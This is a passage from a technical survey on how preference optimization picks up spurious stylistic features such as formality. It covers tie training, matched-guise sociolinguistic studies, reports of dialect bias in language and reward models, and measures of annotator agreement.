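Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse what DPO learns from such data. They divide a response's features into causal ones, which make it better or worse, and spurious ones, which predict the label in the training data but do not affect the response's quality. If users only want correct advice about rice, accuracy is causal and formality is spurious.

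### How a spurious feature gains weight

Write $c$ for the chosen response's lead in accuracy over the rejected one, and $s$ for its lead in formality. Either can be negative. If training changes the model's weights on the two features by $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$, the margin of a pair is

$$m = \beta\,(\theta_c\, c + \theta_s\, s)$$

Moya and colleagues allow any number of features, but two are enough to show the argument, which rests on three assumptions. First, the model scores a response by adding up weighted features, and training changes only the weights. Second, changing a spurious feature while keeping the causal ones fixed does not change what people prefer. Third, the margins stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic curve. At a margin of 1, the line gives a probability of 75%, close to the true 73%, but at a margin of 3 it gives 125%, so the approximation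 fails for a model that training has changed a lot.

Under these assumptions, the weight on formality settles at

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The denominator is positive, so the numerator decides whether formality gains weight and in which direction.

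The first term in the numerator contains $\mathbb{E}[s]$, the average difference in formality between winners and losers. If winners are more formal on average, formality gains weight from the first training step.

The second term contains $\mathbb{E}[cs]$, which measures how formality and accuracy go together within pairs. This term can give formality a weight even when winners and losers are equally formal on average. Suppose that in half of the pairs the winner is far more accurate ($c = 3$) and more formal, and in the other half it is slightly more accurate ($c = 1$) and more casual. The average of $s$ is zero, but the numerator is −2, so the model learns to prefer casual answers. This happens because the weight on accuracy already fits the pairs with a large accuracy gap, so most of the remaining loss comes from the pairs with a small gap, where the casual answer won. Moya and colleagues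 call this effect correlation leakage.

They prove that if either the average difference or the correlation is nonzero, the weight on the spurious feature is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms happen to cancel.

The second assumption implies that raters never choose formality for its own sake, so it excludes shared stylistic bias. But Moya and colleagues also mention raters' preference for longer or more formal answers as one source of spurious features. The formula covers these raters too, because it uses only averages and does not depend on why winners are more formal. A developer therefore can't conclude that raters liked formality just because the trained model became more formal.

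### Correct labels and unlimited data

The formula does not include the number of pairs. More data from the same source makes the estimates of the averages more precise but does not change the averages or the weight they imply.

A small example shows this without the straight-line approximation. In every pair the more accurate response wins, so all the labels are correct. The model's internal cue for accuracy identifies that response in only 80% of pairs. The more accurate response is also the more formal one in 70% of pairs, independently of whether the cue is correct. DPO's loss is then lowest when the accuracy cue contributes $\log 4$, or 1.39, to the margin and formality contributes $\log\frac{7}{3}$, or 0.85.

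When two answers differ only in style, the accuracy cue does not contribute to the margin. The margin is still 0.85 in favor of the formal answer, the same as if 70% of raters had voted for it, even though no rater in this example prefers formality. At a beta of 0.1, this margin multiplies the odds of the formal answer by about 4,800.

The example also points to a limit of the theorem. If the accuracy cue were perfect, formality would add nothing to the prediction. More generally, suppose raters choose according to Bradley-Terry from causal features alone, the model represents those features exactly, and nothing else restricts its weights. Then, by a standard result about logistic regression, the loss is lowest when the weight on formality doesn't change, and training with enough data will find that solution. The two terms in the numerator cancel. Moya and colleagues simulated roughly this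 case. The spurious weight rose early in training and then drifted downwards, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps.

So correct labels and unlimited data are not enough when the model measures quality imperfectly, when raters favor the style, or when their choices follow a rule the model can't express. At least one of these probably holds in any real dataset. But the theorem is narrower than it first appears, and a model that judges quality better should rely less on style. The WorldPM project on large preference models, discussed in a later section, found that reliance on style falls with scale.

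The weight on formality does harm only if the correlation between formality and accuracy changes after training. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall in use into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and an error from the change in correlations, which remains however much data the developer collects. In the example above, the accuracy cue still outweighs formality when the two conflict, by 1.39 to 0.85. If the more accurate response had been more formal in 85% of training pairs, formality would contribute 1.73, and the model would choose the formal answer even when the accuracy cue favored the other.

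### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training to reduce such weights. A developer collects pairs whose two responses are equally good but differ in spurious features. For each pair, the developer either picks the chosen response at random or includes the pair twice, once with each response as the chosen one. The developer then mixes these ties with ordinary preference pairs and trains with the usual loss.

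With both labels, the loss on a tie is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of one of the responses, say the formal one. At $m = 0$ the loss is 1.39, at 1 it is 1.63 and at 3 it is 3.10. It rises in the same way for negative margins, so the lowest point is at zero.

The two opposite labels on a tied pair don't cancel out, because the logistic loss pushes harder on wrong predictions than on right ones. When the margin is 1 in favour of the formal answer, the label favouring that answer pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The net push shrinks the margin until it reaches zero, so extra ties can't make the model dislike formality, at least if the labels balance exactly.

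Since the responses are equally accurate, the weight on accuracy doesn't affect the pair's margin. Training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the weights on the features that differ, and the developer doesn't need to know which features those are. If the tied responses also differ in their use of semicolons, the weight on semicolons shrinks too.

Adding ties to the earlier example shows the size of the effect. If 30% of the training pairs are formal-casual ties with balanced labels, the contribution of formality falls from 0.85 to 0.49, while that of the accuracy cue barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.34. The reduction is larger when the ties differ more in style than ordinary pairs do. Moya and colleagues derive an upper bound for a simple case in which the spurious features vary equally and independently:

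$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is the average squared difference in each spurious feature in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity in the tied pairs.

| Share of ties | Ties differ in style as much as ordinary pairs | Squared style differences five times larger in ties |
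|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 90% of the weight remains | at most 64% |
| 30% | at most 70% | at most 32% |
| 50% | at most 50% | at most 17% |

The proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the forces that create the spurious weight. In simulations with linear models, pairs whose responses were nearly equal in quality worked much like exact ties, as long as the quality differences were small compared with the style differences and unrelated to them.

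Training on the same style-only pairs can therefore teach a model to prefer a style or to be indifferent to it, depending on the labels. If 62% of the labels favour the formal answer, DPO at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 134, as calculated in the previous section. If the labels are random, the margin that minimizes the loss is close to zero. Random labels in a small dataset can still favour one style by chance, and including each pair twice, once with each label, removes that imbalance.

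Training on tied pairs makes a model indifferent to style only in the sense that a margin of zero preserves the odds the starting model gave to the two styles. If the starting model wrote formal answers nine times in ten, tie training keeps the preference data from raising that rate but does not lower it.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a forum post, compares tie training with two alternatives. One is to examine each near-tie more closely, decide which response is slightly better, and train on that label. This takes more work, and it is risky because a judge's taste in style is most likely to affect the decision in close calls. The other is to collect pairs in which the better response has less of the unwanted style. Each such pair corrects the weight more strongly than a tie does, but the developer has to know which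 style to target, and too many of these pairs would make the model averse to it.

Thornley and colleagues have the impression that some companies already let raters mark pairs as tied but don't train on those pairs. UltraFeedback would be an obvious source of ties to train on, though many of its tied pairs differ in content.

### Tests on a small network and a hotel task

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small neural network whose inputs mixed causal and spurious features, so that it could not observe either kind separately. Each option had a hidden quality score. The causal features measured this score with some noise, and the spurious features tracked it closely in the training data. They then reversed the spurious correlation, so that better options had the spurious features of worse ones, and measured how often the network still preferred the better option.

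Without ties, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Random guessing would score 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs, but the ties had little visible effect on smaller sets. Because the causal features were noisy, one would expect even unlimited data without ties not to help.

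In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance from the convention center and star rating affected a hotel's true value. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with true value. The "informative" ties were pairs of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details. The other ties differed less in those details.

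| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The models trained on ties saw more data in total, which might explain part of the gain. Thornley and colleagues reply that extra ordinary pairs did not help the neural network, and that the two kinds of ties gave different results with the same amount of data. The second point is stronger because it concerns the same model and task. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should score about the same on all three tests. With the informative ties, the best and worst scores still differed by nine points, so either the model still relied somewhat on those details or the tests were not equally hard.

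None of the irrelevant details in this task is stylistic. Lobby size, for example, is a fact about a hotel that a traveller might even care about. The experiment shows that balanced labels can weaken a learned association in a language model, but it did not test whether this holds for formality or tone.

### Choosing the ties that teach most

Some ties teach nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, calculate the push that one tie gives to the spurious weights when each label counts equally:

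$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

Here $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two responses and $m$ is the margin. The function $\tanh$ is zero at zero and levels off at 1 for large values. The push is therefore zero when the model gives both responses the same score, however different they look, and close to its maximum when the model strongly prefers one of two equally good responses.

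To apply this, the researchers first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They add the ties with the largest margins in either direction to the ordinary pairs, then train again from the original starting point. Ranking the ties doesn't require knowing which features are spurious, but building the pool does. A second rule, which takes more compute, also estimates whether each tie pushes the weights in a useful direction, because correcting one weight in a model with many features can increase overall reliance on spurious ones. The two rules performed about equally well in most of the experiments.

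One of the language model tasks comes close to style-only pairs. It uses prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, chosen so that one response is safe and the other is not, and the safe response is always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into the responses, and in nearly all training pairs the safe one received more. Each tied pair contains a safe response with diamonds and the same response without them, so the content is identical.

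The hotel task in this paper differs from the earlier one, so the figures are not comparable. Both tasks used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table gives accuracy when the correlation is reversed.

| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

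Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5%. Training with 500 selected ties did better than training with 750 random ones on both tasks. The same experiment with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from Alibaba, gave similar results for emojis (71.1% against 63.4%) and a larger gap for hotels (62.6% against 27.2%). However, it was a single run.

Accuracy under reversal can be misleading, because a model that had learned to score diamond emojis lower would also do well on that test. The researchers therefore measured the margins between held-out texts that differed only in their diamonds. After ordinary training, the average squared margin was 20.7, which corresponds to a typical margin of about 4.5, or a 99% preference between two texts with the same words. The average squared margin fell to 2.05 with 500 selected ties and to 0.70 with all 2,000, which is still a typical preference of about 70%. Training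 on ties made the model rely on the emojis much less but did not eliminate their effect.

Training with all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on pairs where diamonds still marked the safe response, as in the training data. Some loss is unavoidable, since diamonds did help to predict the winner there. The method also worked less well on a model that had already been trained. Continuing to train that model with ties raised its accuracy on pairs where diamonds carried no information from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the average squared margin between texts that differed only in diamonds rose from 20.7 to 24.7. Better accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped relying on a style.

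### Ties made from answers to other questions

Building a tie by hand requires some idea of which feature is spurious. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement by reusing responses to other prompts. For the question about freezing rice, they might pair an essay on Napoleon with a recipe for soup and label them a tie. Neither text answers the question, so a reward model that prefers the essay for its length or bold headings is responding to something unrelated to the prompt. They also add pairs in which a response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt.

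This approach suits register in one respect, because it discourages a preference for formality regardless of the question but still lets the model prefer formal answers to questions that call for them.

The robust reward model, trained from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, against 80.6% for an ordinary one. It did worse on the benchmark's reasoning questions, scoring 90.6% against the ordinary model's 94.6%. Language models trained with DPO on the robust model's choices wrote shorter answers than those trained on the ordinary model's choices, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. They also won more comparisons against GPT-4 after a correction for length, 52.5% compared with 33.5%. In a separate test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses in the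 training data. The ordinary reward model then selected answers with that opening more often than the robust one did.

The ties contributed little to these gains. Without them, the length-corrected win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and the overall MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit must have come from the pairs with one relevant and one irrelevant response, so *RRM* is weak evidence for tie training. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory of tie training doesn't cover *RRM*'s ties either, because two answers to different questions differ in content as well as style.

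### Who decides that two responses are equal

With tie training, stylistic bias can enter through the choice of pairs instead of the labels. Suppose the judge who selects the ties likes formal writing. He may call a formal answer with a small error equal to a casual answer without one. With balanced labels, the loss on this pair is lowest when the model also scores the two answers equally, so the model learns to weigh formality against accuracy as the judge did. The simulations with near-ties don't test for this, because their differences in quality were unrelated to their differences in style.

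A commenter on the forum post raised a version of this objection, that developers can observe only whether a response looks good to a judge, not whether it is good. They suggested that ties might still help if a careful judge selected them and a hasty one supplied the ordinary labels. Responses that look equal after careful checking would often differ in how good they look at a glance, so training on them as ties would reduce the weight on first impressions. Thornley and colleagues agreed, and accepted that tie training can't take a model beyond the best available judge.

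To make a style-only pair, a developer can have a model reword one response and then check that the advice is the same. This takes less judgement than comparing two independent answers. Such rewrites are also used to test reward models, as a later section describes. Emojis are an easier case than register because deleting them restores the original text exactly.

Checking the advice doesn't show whether users care about the style. If most people find the formal rice answer clearer, or trust it more, formality is part of what makes the answer good, and balanced labels teach the model to ignore something its users want. A style can also be spurious for some users but not for others. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' own objectives can confound preference data. A lawyer drafting a contract and a student asking about homework will send different prompts and may want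 different registers, so pooled data can make formality look like a property of good legal answers when it is partly a preference of the people who ask legal questions. Labeling every formal-casual pair by coin flip would remove the lawyer's preference from the data along with the accidental correlation.

The developer decides which styles count as spurious, and preference labels alone can't show whether that decision is right. Before replacing the labels on style-only pairs with coin flips, the developer can collect real ratings on a sample of those pairs. If raters split almost evenly, and the same people change their answers when asked again, the coin flips discard little information. If 80% choose the formal answer for legal questions, the developer should probably keep those labels.

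How much of this carries over to ordinary preference training is uncertain. The tests used language models with one billion and four billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. The researchers planted the correlations and made them very strong, whereas in real data many weak ones overlap. The tests also measured which of two given texts a model scores higher, so they don't show whether its own writing changed. That matters because the texts in a style-only tie are nearly identical, and training on such pairs can move probability to unintended responses, as the previous section described. Balanced labels may limit this shift, since the push disappears as the margin approaches zero, but it starts out strongest on the ties with the largest margins.

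## Sociolinguistic experiments on the same message in different registers

Sociolinguists collected ratings of messages that differ only in language long before anyone trained a model on such pairs. In 1958 and 1959, Wallace Lambert and three colleagues recorded four bilingual men reading the same passage in English and in French. College students from the Montreal area, who believed that each recording came from a different person, then rated the speakers' personalities. Because the same man had produced both versions, a consistent difference in his ratings probably reflected what the students thought of the two languages and the people who speak them. Researchers call this the matched-guise method and each recorded version a guise.

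### The Montreal experiments

In *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, a thesis that followed up this work, Preston (1963) explains the scoring. Students rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability, using six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". For each student and trait, Lambert and colleagues subtracted the rating of a man's French guise from that of his English guise. A score of +3 on intelligence meant that the student rated the same man three points more intelligent when he spoke English.

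Both English-speaking and French-speaking students generally rated the English guises more favourably. The ratings correlated little with separate measures of the students' attitudes, so Lambert and colleagues concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes shared by the whole community. But French-speaking students rated the French guises higher for religiosity and kindness, according to a course handout by the linguist Harold Schiffman.

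Preston noticed that Lambert's speakers were poorly matched. All the English guises were middle class, but one man spoke Parisian French and another a lower-class rural variety, so listeners may have rated the French guises lower partly because of class. In Preston's own experiment, 172 students rated eight educated speakers, half of them women, and the results were much less uniform than Lambert's. English-speaking students of both sexes thought the French Canadian women more intelligent and ambitious when they spoke French than when they spoke English, but preferred the men in English. French-speaking students mostly rated European French above English, and English above Canadian French.

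Preston also compared the effect of changing the language with that of changing the speaker. Significant differences were almost twice as common between two similar speakers as between guises, and the guise differences for two similar speakers often went in opposite directions. Conclusions drawn from a few style-only pairs have the same problem. If raters prefer the formal rice answer, they may like something about that particular sentence, so it takes many differently worded pairs to show a preference for formality.

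Attitudes also change over time. *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014) sorts the ratings into status (how useful a language is for getting ahead) and solidarity (attachment and belonging). In 1977, Quebec passed a law that strengthened French at work and in schools. By 1984, French speakers in Montreal rated French and English equally on solidarity but still gave English more status. A 2004 experiment with a representative sample of 610 people in the city found English ahead on both again. *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal* (Laur, 2016) used that experiment to test how far a listener's own language group explains the ratings, and concluded that some earlier interpretations needed revising.

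In 2007, Kircher gave 147 young Montrealers both a matched-guise test and a questionnaire. On the questionnaire, they acknowledged that an attachment to French was socially desirable, but in the matched-guise test they rated the voices more warmly in English. Raters who say they don't care about formality may likewise choose the formal answer most of the time, so a developer can't replace preference labels with a survey question.

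### From a page of ratings to a single label

A style-only preference pair is structured like a pair of guises, because the question and the advice stay fixed, as Lambert's passage did, and only the wording changes. But the Montreal students filled in a page of ratings for each voice without knowing that any two came from the same speaker, whereas a preference rater usually sees both responses at once and makes one choice.

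That choice merges judgements that the Montreal scales kept apart. Suppose the formal answer seems more competent by 0.6 points and less warm by 0.6 points, and the rater weighs these two impressions:

$$r_{\text{formal}} - r_{\text{casual}} = 0.6\,a - 0.6\,b$$

Here $a$ is the weight on competence and $b$ is the weight on warmth. For a question about tax, a rater might use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the formal answer a lead of 0.36 and a 59% chance of winning under Bradley-Terry. For a question about a break-up, the same rater might reverse the weights, and the formal answer's chance falls to 41%. With equal numbers of both questions, formal answers win half the time, so style appears to make no difference in the pooled labels.

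There is some evidence of such a split with chatbots. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Chatbots language design*, describe an experiment in which people found a chatbot that wrote modern English easier to use and one that wrote Shakespearean English more fun. In another, people rated a chatbot as friendlier and more likeable when it had several human-like features, including informal language, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of informal language separately.

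### Experiments with written text

Voices carry information that text lacks, so experiments with written messages are closer to preference labelling than experiments with speech. In 2016, Julie Boland and Robin Queen had 83 people read emailed replies to an advertisement for a housemate. Some replies contained typing errors such as "teh", and others mixed up words such as "to" and "too". Readers thought less of writers who made errors, and less agreeable readers reacted more strongly to the mixed-up words. This is evidence for annotator idiosyncrasy, since readers' reactions to the same wording varied with a stable trait. However, spelling errors aren't a register, and a dislike of them may not predict a dislike of informal wording such as "Yep!"

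Chaves and colleagues tested register more directly, using answers that three staff members from the visitor centre in Flagstaff, Arizona, gave to tourists over Facebook Messenger. The researchers reworded the answers to match the grammar of DailyDialog, a collection of conversations written for learners of English. As a check, 88 people rated how similar the information was in the two versions of 54 of the answers. The estimated average was 87, on a scale where 100 meant exactly the same.

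Another 178 people, told that the answers would come from a chatbot, chose between the original and reworded versions. For each question they picked the answer that was more appropriate for a tourist assistant, more credible, or better as a user experience. They generally preferred the originals. They selected "I don't know" in 77 of 4,806 judgements (1.6%) and skipped another 11.

People preferred a mix of formal and casual features. They tended to choose answers with fewer formal connectives such as "however", but when judging appropriateness and credibility they also favoured answers with fewer contractions. They liked first-person pronouns and clauses joined by words such as "and". A developer who measured only overall formality would have missed most of these preferences.

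Some of the differences may not have been stylistic. One original answer mentioned discount coupons "inside the visitor's center behind the desk", but the reworded version left out the desk, which might matter to a tourist looking for them. The originals also came from professionals writing naturally, while the researchers produced the other versions by replacing phrases with the help of a script. The rewordings received somewhat more negative quality ratings, although the difference was not statistically significant.

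Chaves and colleagues conclude that register predicts people's choices better than individual differences do, because their statistical model selected features of the wording and no variables for individual participants. This is weaker evidence against individual differences than it seems, because a participant's variable could only show whether that person chose originals unusually often. If one person liked contractions and another hated them, both could choose originals at the average rate, and the model would not capture the difference. The model was also only slightly more accurate than always guessing the original.

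### How researchers measure register

To reword the answers, Chaves and colleagues needed a numerical description of register. They used a method that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. Software counts grammatical features in each text, such as pronouns, contractions, nouns and prepositions, and adjusts the counts for length. A statistical procedure then finds groups of features that rise and fall together across many texts, and each group forms a dimension. A text's score on a dimension is

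$$D = \sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{j \in N} z_j$$

where $z$ is how far a feature's count lies from the average, in standard deviations. $P$ contains the features that become more common towards one end of the dimension, and $N$ those that become more common towards the other.

Biber's first dimension runs from involved text, with many pronouns and contractions, to informational text, with many nouns and prepositions. The DailyDialog conversations scored 30.5 on it, while the three tourist assistants scored 14.7, 5.7 and −5.0. On a separate dimension for formality, the conversations scored slightly higher than the assistants, though the difference was not significant. So text can be much more conversational without being less formal, and a single scale from "formal" to "casual" is a simplification.

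Biber's first dimension, the contrast between involved and informational writing, seems to be the most robust. In *Neurobiber*, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect 96 features of this kind and applied it to a large collection of web texts. The first dimension reappeared clearly, but some of the others merged.

This method is unreliable for short texts. The casual rice answer has one contraction in 21 words, or 48 per thousand, and writing "it will" instead of "it'll" would reduce that rate to zero. Alkiek and colleagues therefore let users record only whether a feature occurs in each block of, say, 100 words, but the two rice answers together are shorter than one such block. Biber's dimensions are better suited to large collections of responses, and a later section uses them to compare base and instruction-tuned models.

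The alternative is to ask people how formal a text sounds. Ellie Pavlick and Joel Tetreault did this in 2016 for sentences from news, blogs, emails and a question-answering website. They gave raters only a brief description of formality and averaged five ratings per sentence on a seven-point scale from very informal to very formal. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, notes that people label register reliably only when the definition is precise enough, which can be hard to achieve.

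Averaging can compensate for unreliable raters. If a single rating has a reliability of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings as

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.4, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.77. A preference pair with one label has nothing to average. Formality scores can therefore describe the two responses fairly reliably even when the label on the pair is mostly noise.

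### When formal wording serves a purpose

Many linguists would say that wording serves a purpose, so a preference for one wording over another may be more than the taste or prejudice it has looked like so far. On the functional view of register, which Argamon adopts from Biber and Susan Conrad, linguistic features occur together because they help people do something in a particular situation.

The case for formal wording is strongest in a legal letter, where the writer has to state who owes what and under which conditions to a reader who may be looking for a way out. Repeating "the tenant" instead of writing "he" prevents confusion about who is meant, and "provided that" makes a condition explicit. Friends chatting by text share a lot of context and can ask if something is unclear, so pronouns and contractions save them time with little risk of misunderstanding. A rater who prefers formal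 wording in the letter and casual wording in the chat is judging how well each text serves its purpose, so there is no bias for a developer to correct.

Chaves and colleagues explain their results by arguing that tourists, who often look for information on a phone while travelling, want it quickly, and that words such as "however" slow them down. One participant praised a reworded answer for having "less fluff to the sentence". The explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the results. If people had preferred answers with more nouns, they could have said that nouns pack more information into less space. A stronger test would measure whether readers find the right trail or car park sooner with one version.

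Some preferences have no functional explanation. Preston's students also guessed the speakers' heights, and the English-speaking students thought the French Canadian men were taller when they spoke English, a difference that the purpose of a philosophical passage doesn't explain.

A developer can separate fit from a general bias by varying the situation, because a rater bias would produce a similar lean for every kind of question. Suppose raters choose the formal answer 80% of the time for legal questions and 40% of the time for cooking questions. A model that takes the prompt into account can learn a margin of 1.39 in favour of formal legal answers and 0.41 in favour of casual cooking answers. If the model learns only one general preference from equal numbers of both, the formal share averages 60% and the margin is 0.41 towards formality everywhere, which is the wrong direction for cooking.

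### The audience that a rater imagines

This test assumes that the rater knows the situation, and many prompts don't describe one. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" could come from a student or from the manager of a care home. Argamon describes a tradition in linguistics in which three things determine register: the subject and activity (field), the relationship between speaker and audience (tenor), and the channel and organisation of the text (mode). A bare prompt usually makes the subject clear but not the relationship.

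In his 1984 theory of audience design, the sociolinguist Allan Bell argued that speakers change their style mainly in response to their listeners. He had studied newsreaders in New Zealand who worked for two radio stations in the same building. They read similar news on both, but pronounced it more casually for the local community station than for the national one. Bell also distinguished the addressee from others who may hear, such as an overhearer whom the speaker knows about but isn't talking to.

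A preference rater is more like an overhearer than an addressee, because the response is meant for a user the rater never meets. Raters can choose the answer they would like to receive, the one they think the user would like, or the one they think the company paying them wants. Unless the instructions specify which, raters with the same views about register can label the same pair differently.

Suppose all raters would choose the formal rice answer 80% of the time when picturing a care-home manager and 40% of the time when picturing a student, and half of them picture each. The formal share is then 60%, and two different raters agree 52% of the time. If each rater always pictures the same person, they match their own earlier labels 60% of the time, and disagreement between raters looks like personal taste. If they picture one of the two at random each time, they match only 52% of the time,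 and the disagreement looks like noise. The imagined audience is a form of the hidden context described earlier. Stating an audience in the instructions is an easy remedy. Chaves and colleagues did something similar when they asked which answer suited a tourist assistant.

### Dialect tests of language models

The matched-guise method can also measure a model's own associations. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to African American English, which Mire and colleagues, discussed below, call African American Language. They gave models a text in this dialect or in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up", and neither mentioned race.

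The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English included "lazy", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists had recorded Americans' stereotypes about African Americans at several points between 1933 and 2012. The models' associations agreed most with the stereotypes from 1933 and were even more negative. The models were also more likely to assign speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and to sentence them to death in hypothetical murder trials.

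Human feedback did not remove these associations. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but when they gave it text in the dialect, the top adjectives included "suspicious" and "aggressive". GPT-3.5, which also had human feedback training, showed the same contrast. Models such as GPT-2, which had no human feedback training, also linked the dialect to negative traits, so a model can associate a style with such traits before preference training. Comparing these models with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of feedback, because they are smaller and learned from different data.

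Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, including some trained with DPO. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench preference pairs into African American Language. Every model became worse at picking the preferred response, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

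They also compared the scores that models gave to the same text in the two varieties. The table shows the range of effect sizes across the 17 models. A positive number means that mainstream English scored higher. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Texts compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses converted by rules | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Texts written or translated by people | −0.65 | 0.34 |
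| Converted responses to a prompt in African American Language | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Converted responses to a prompt in mainstream English | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The results in the second row are mixed. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly tweets and were scored without a prompt, so they were unlike the data that reward models learn from. For the converted texts, speakers of the dialect had rated the output of the spelling rules as only moderately natural, at 3.0 out of 5, so the models may have penalised odd spelling as well as dialect. The size of the bias in ordinary use is therefore uncertain.

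The last two rows test whether the models favoured whichever variety matched the user's. If they did, the preference should have reversed when the prompt was in African American Language, but it was only slightly weaker. However, users don't always want a match. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

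Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data used to train reward models, and suggest that its scarcity partly explains the lower accuracy. A reward model may score wording badly just because it is unfamiliar, so these results don't show that raters penalised the dialect. An unusual register could score badly for the same reason.

People grow up with a dialect, and marking down a helpful answer for its dialect usually penalises a group of speakers without making answers more useful. Most people choose between several registers, so a preference for one may reflect its purpose. Dialect and register are harder to separate in individual words. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of African American English separately, and each evoked the stereotypes, including the spelling of "-ing" as "-in". Many English speakers of all backgrounds write "feelin" when they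 are being casual. A model that learns from style-only pairs to avoid such spellings could therefore become both more formal and less favourable to the dialect, even if the raters were thinking only about register.

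## How far annotators agree about style

To find out whether raters share a taste for formal answers, a developer can have several people label the same pairs and count how often they agree. In published preference data, two people usually agree between 55% and 80% of the time. The developer can't tell from this rate alone whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because they would choose differently if they labeled the same pair again.

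### What the figures measure

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed agreement and $P(E)$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often raters use each label. If they choose each side equally often and agree on 60% of pairs, kappa is 0.2.

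Kappa can be zero even when raters agree about almost everything. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use remembered preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero.

When raters share a taste in style, their kappa can depend on how the labels are recorded. Suppose two raters each pick the formal answer in 90% of formal-casual pairs, and their exceptions are independent, so they agree on 82% of pairs. If a researcher records the labels as "formal" and "casual", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If she records them as "left" and "right", and the formal answer appears equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. A reader who sees only the kappa could conclude that the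 raters agree no more than chance would predict, or that they agree fairly well.

Some studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead. It has a similar scale but also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

### Asking the same person twice

As the earlier examples of mixed groups showed, we have to compare agreement between raters with how often one rater repeats his own choice. Suppose a rater picks the formal answer in a given pair with probability $q$, which can differ from rater to rater. If the choices are independent, then

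$$P(\text{one rater agrees with himself}) - P(\text{two raters agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the variance of $q$ across raters. The difference is zero when everyone has the same lean, and 50 percentage points when half the raters always choose the formal answer and half never do. Real cases can come close to the second extreme: a later section describes two readers who were consistent with themselves about the phrase "rather than" but seldom agreed with each other.

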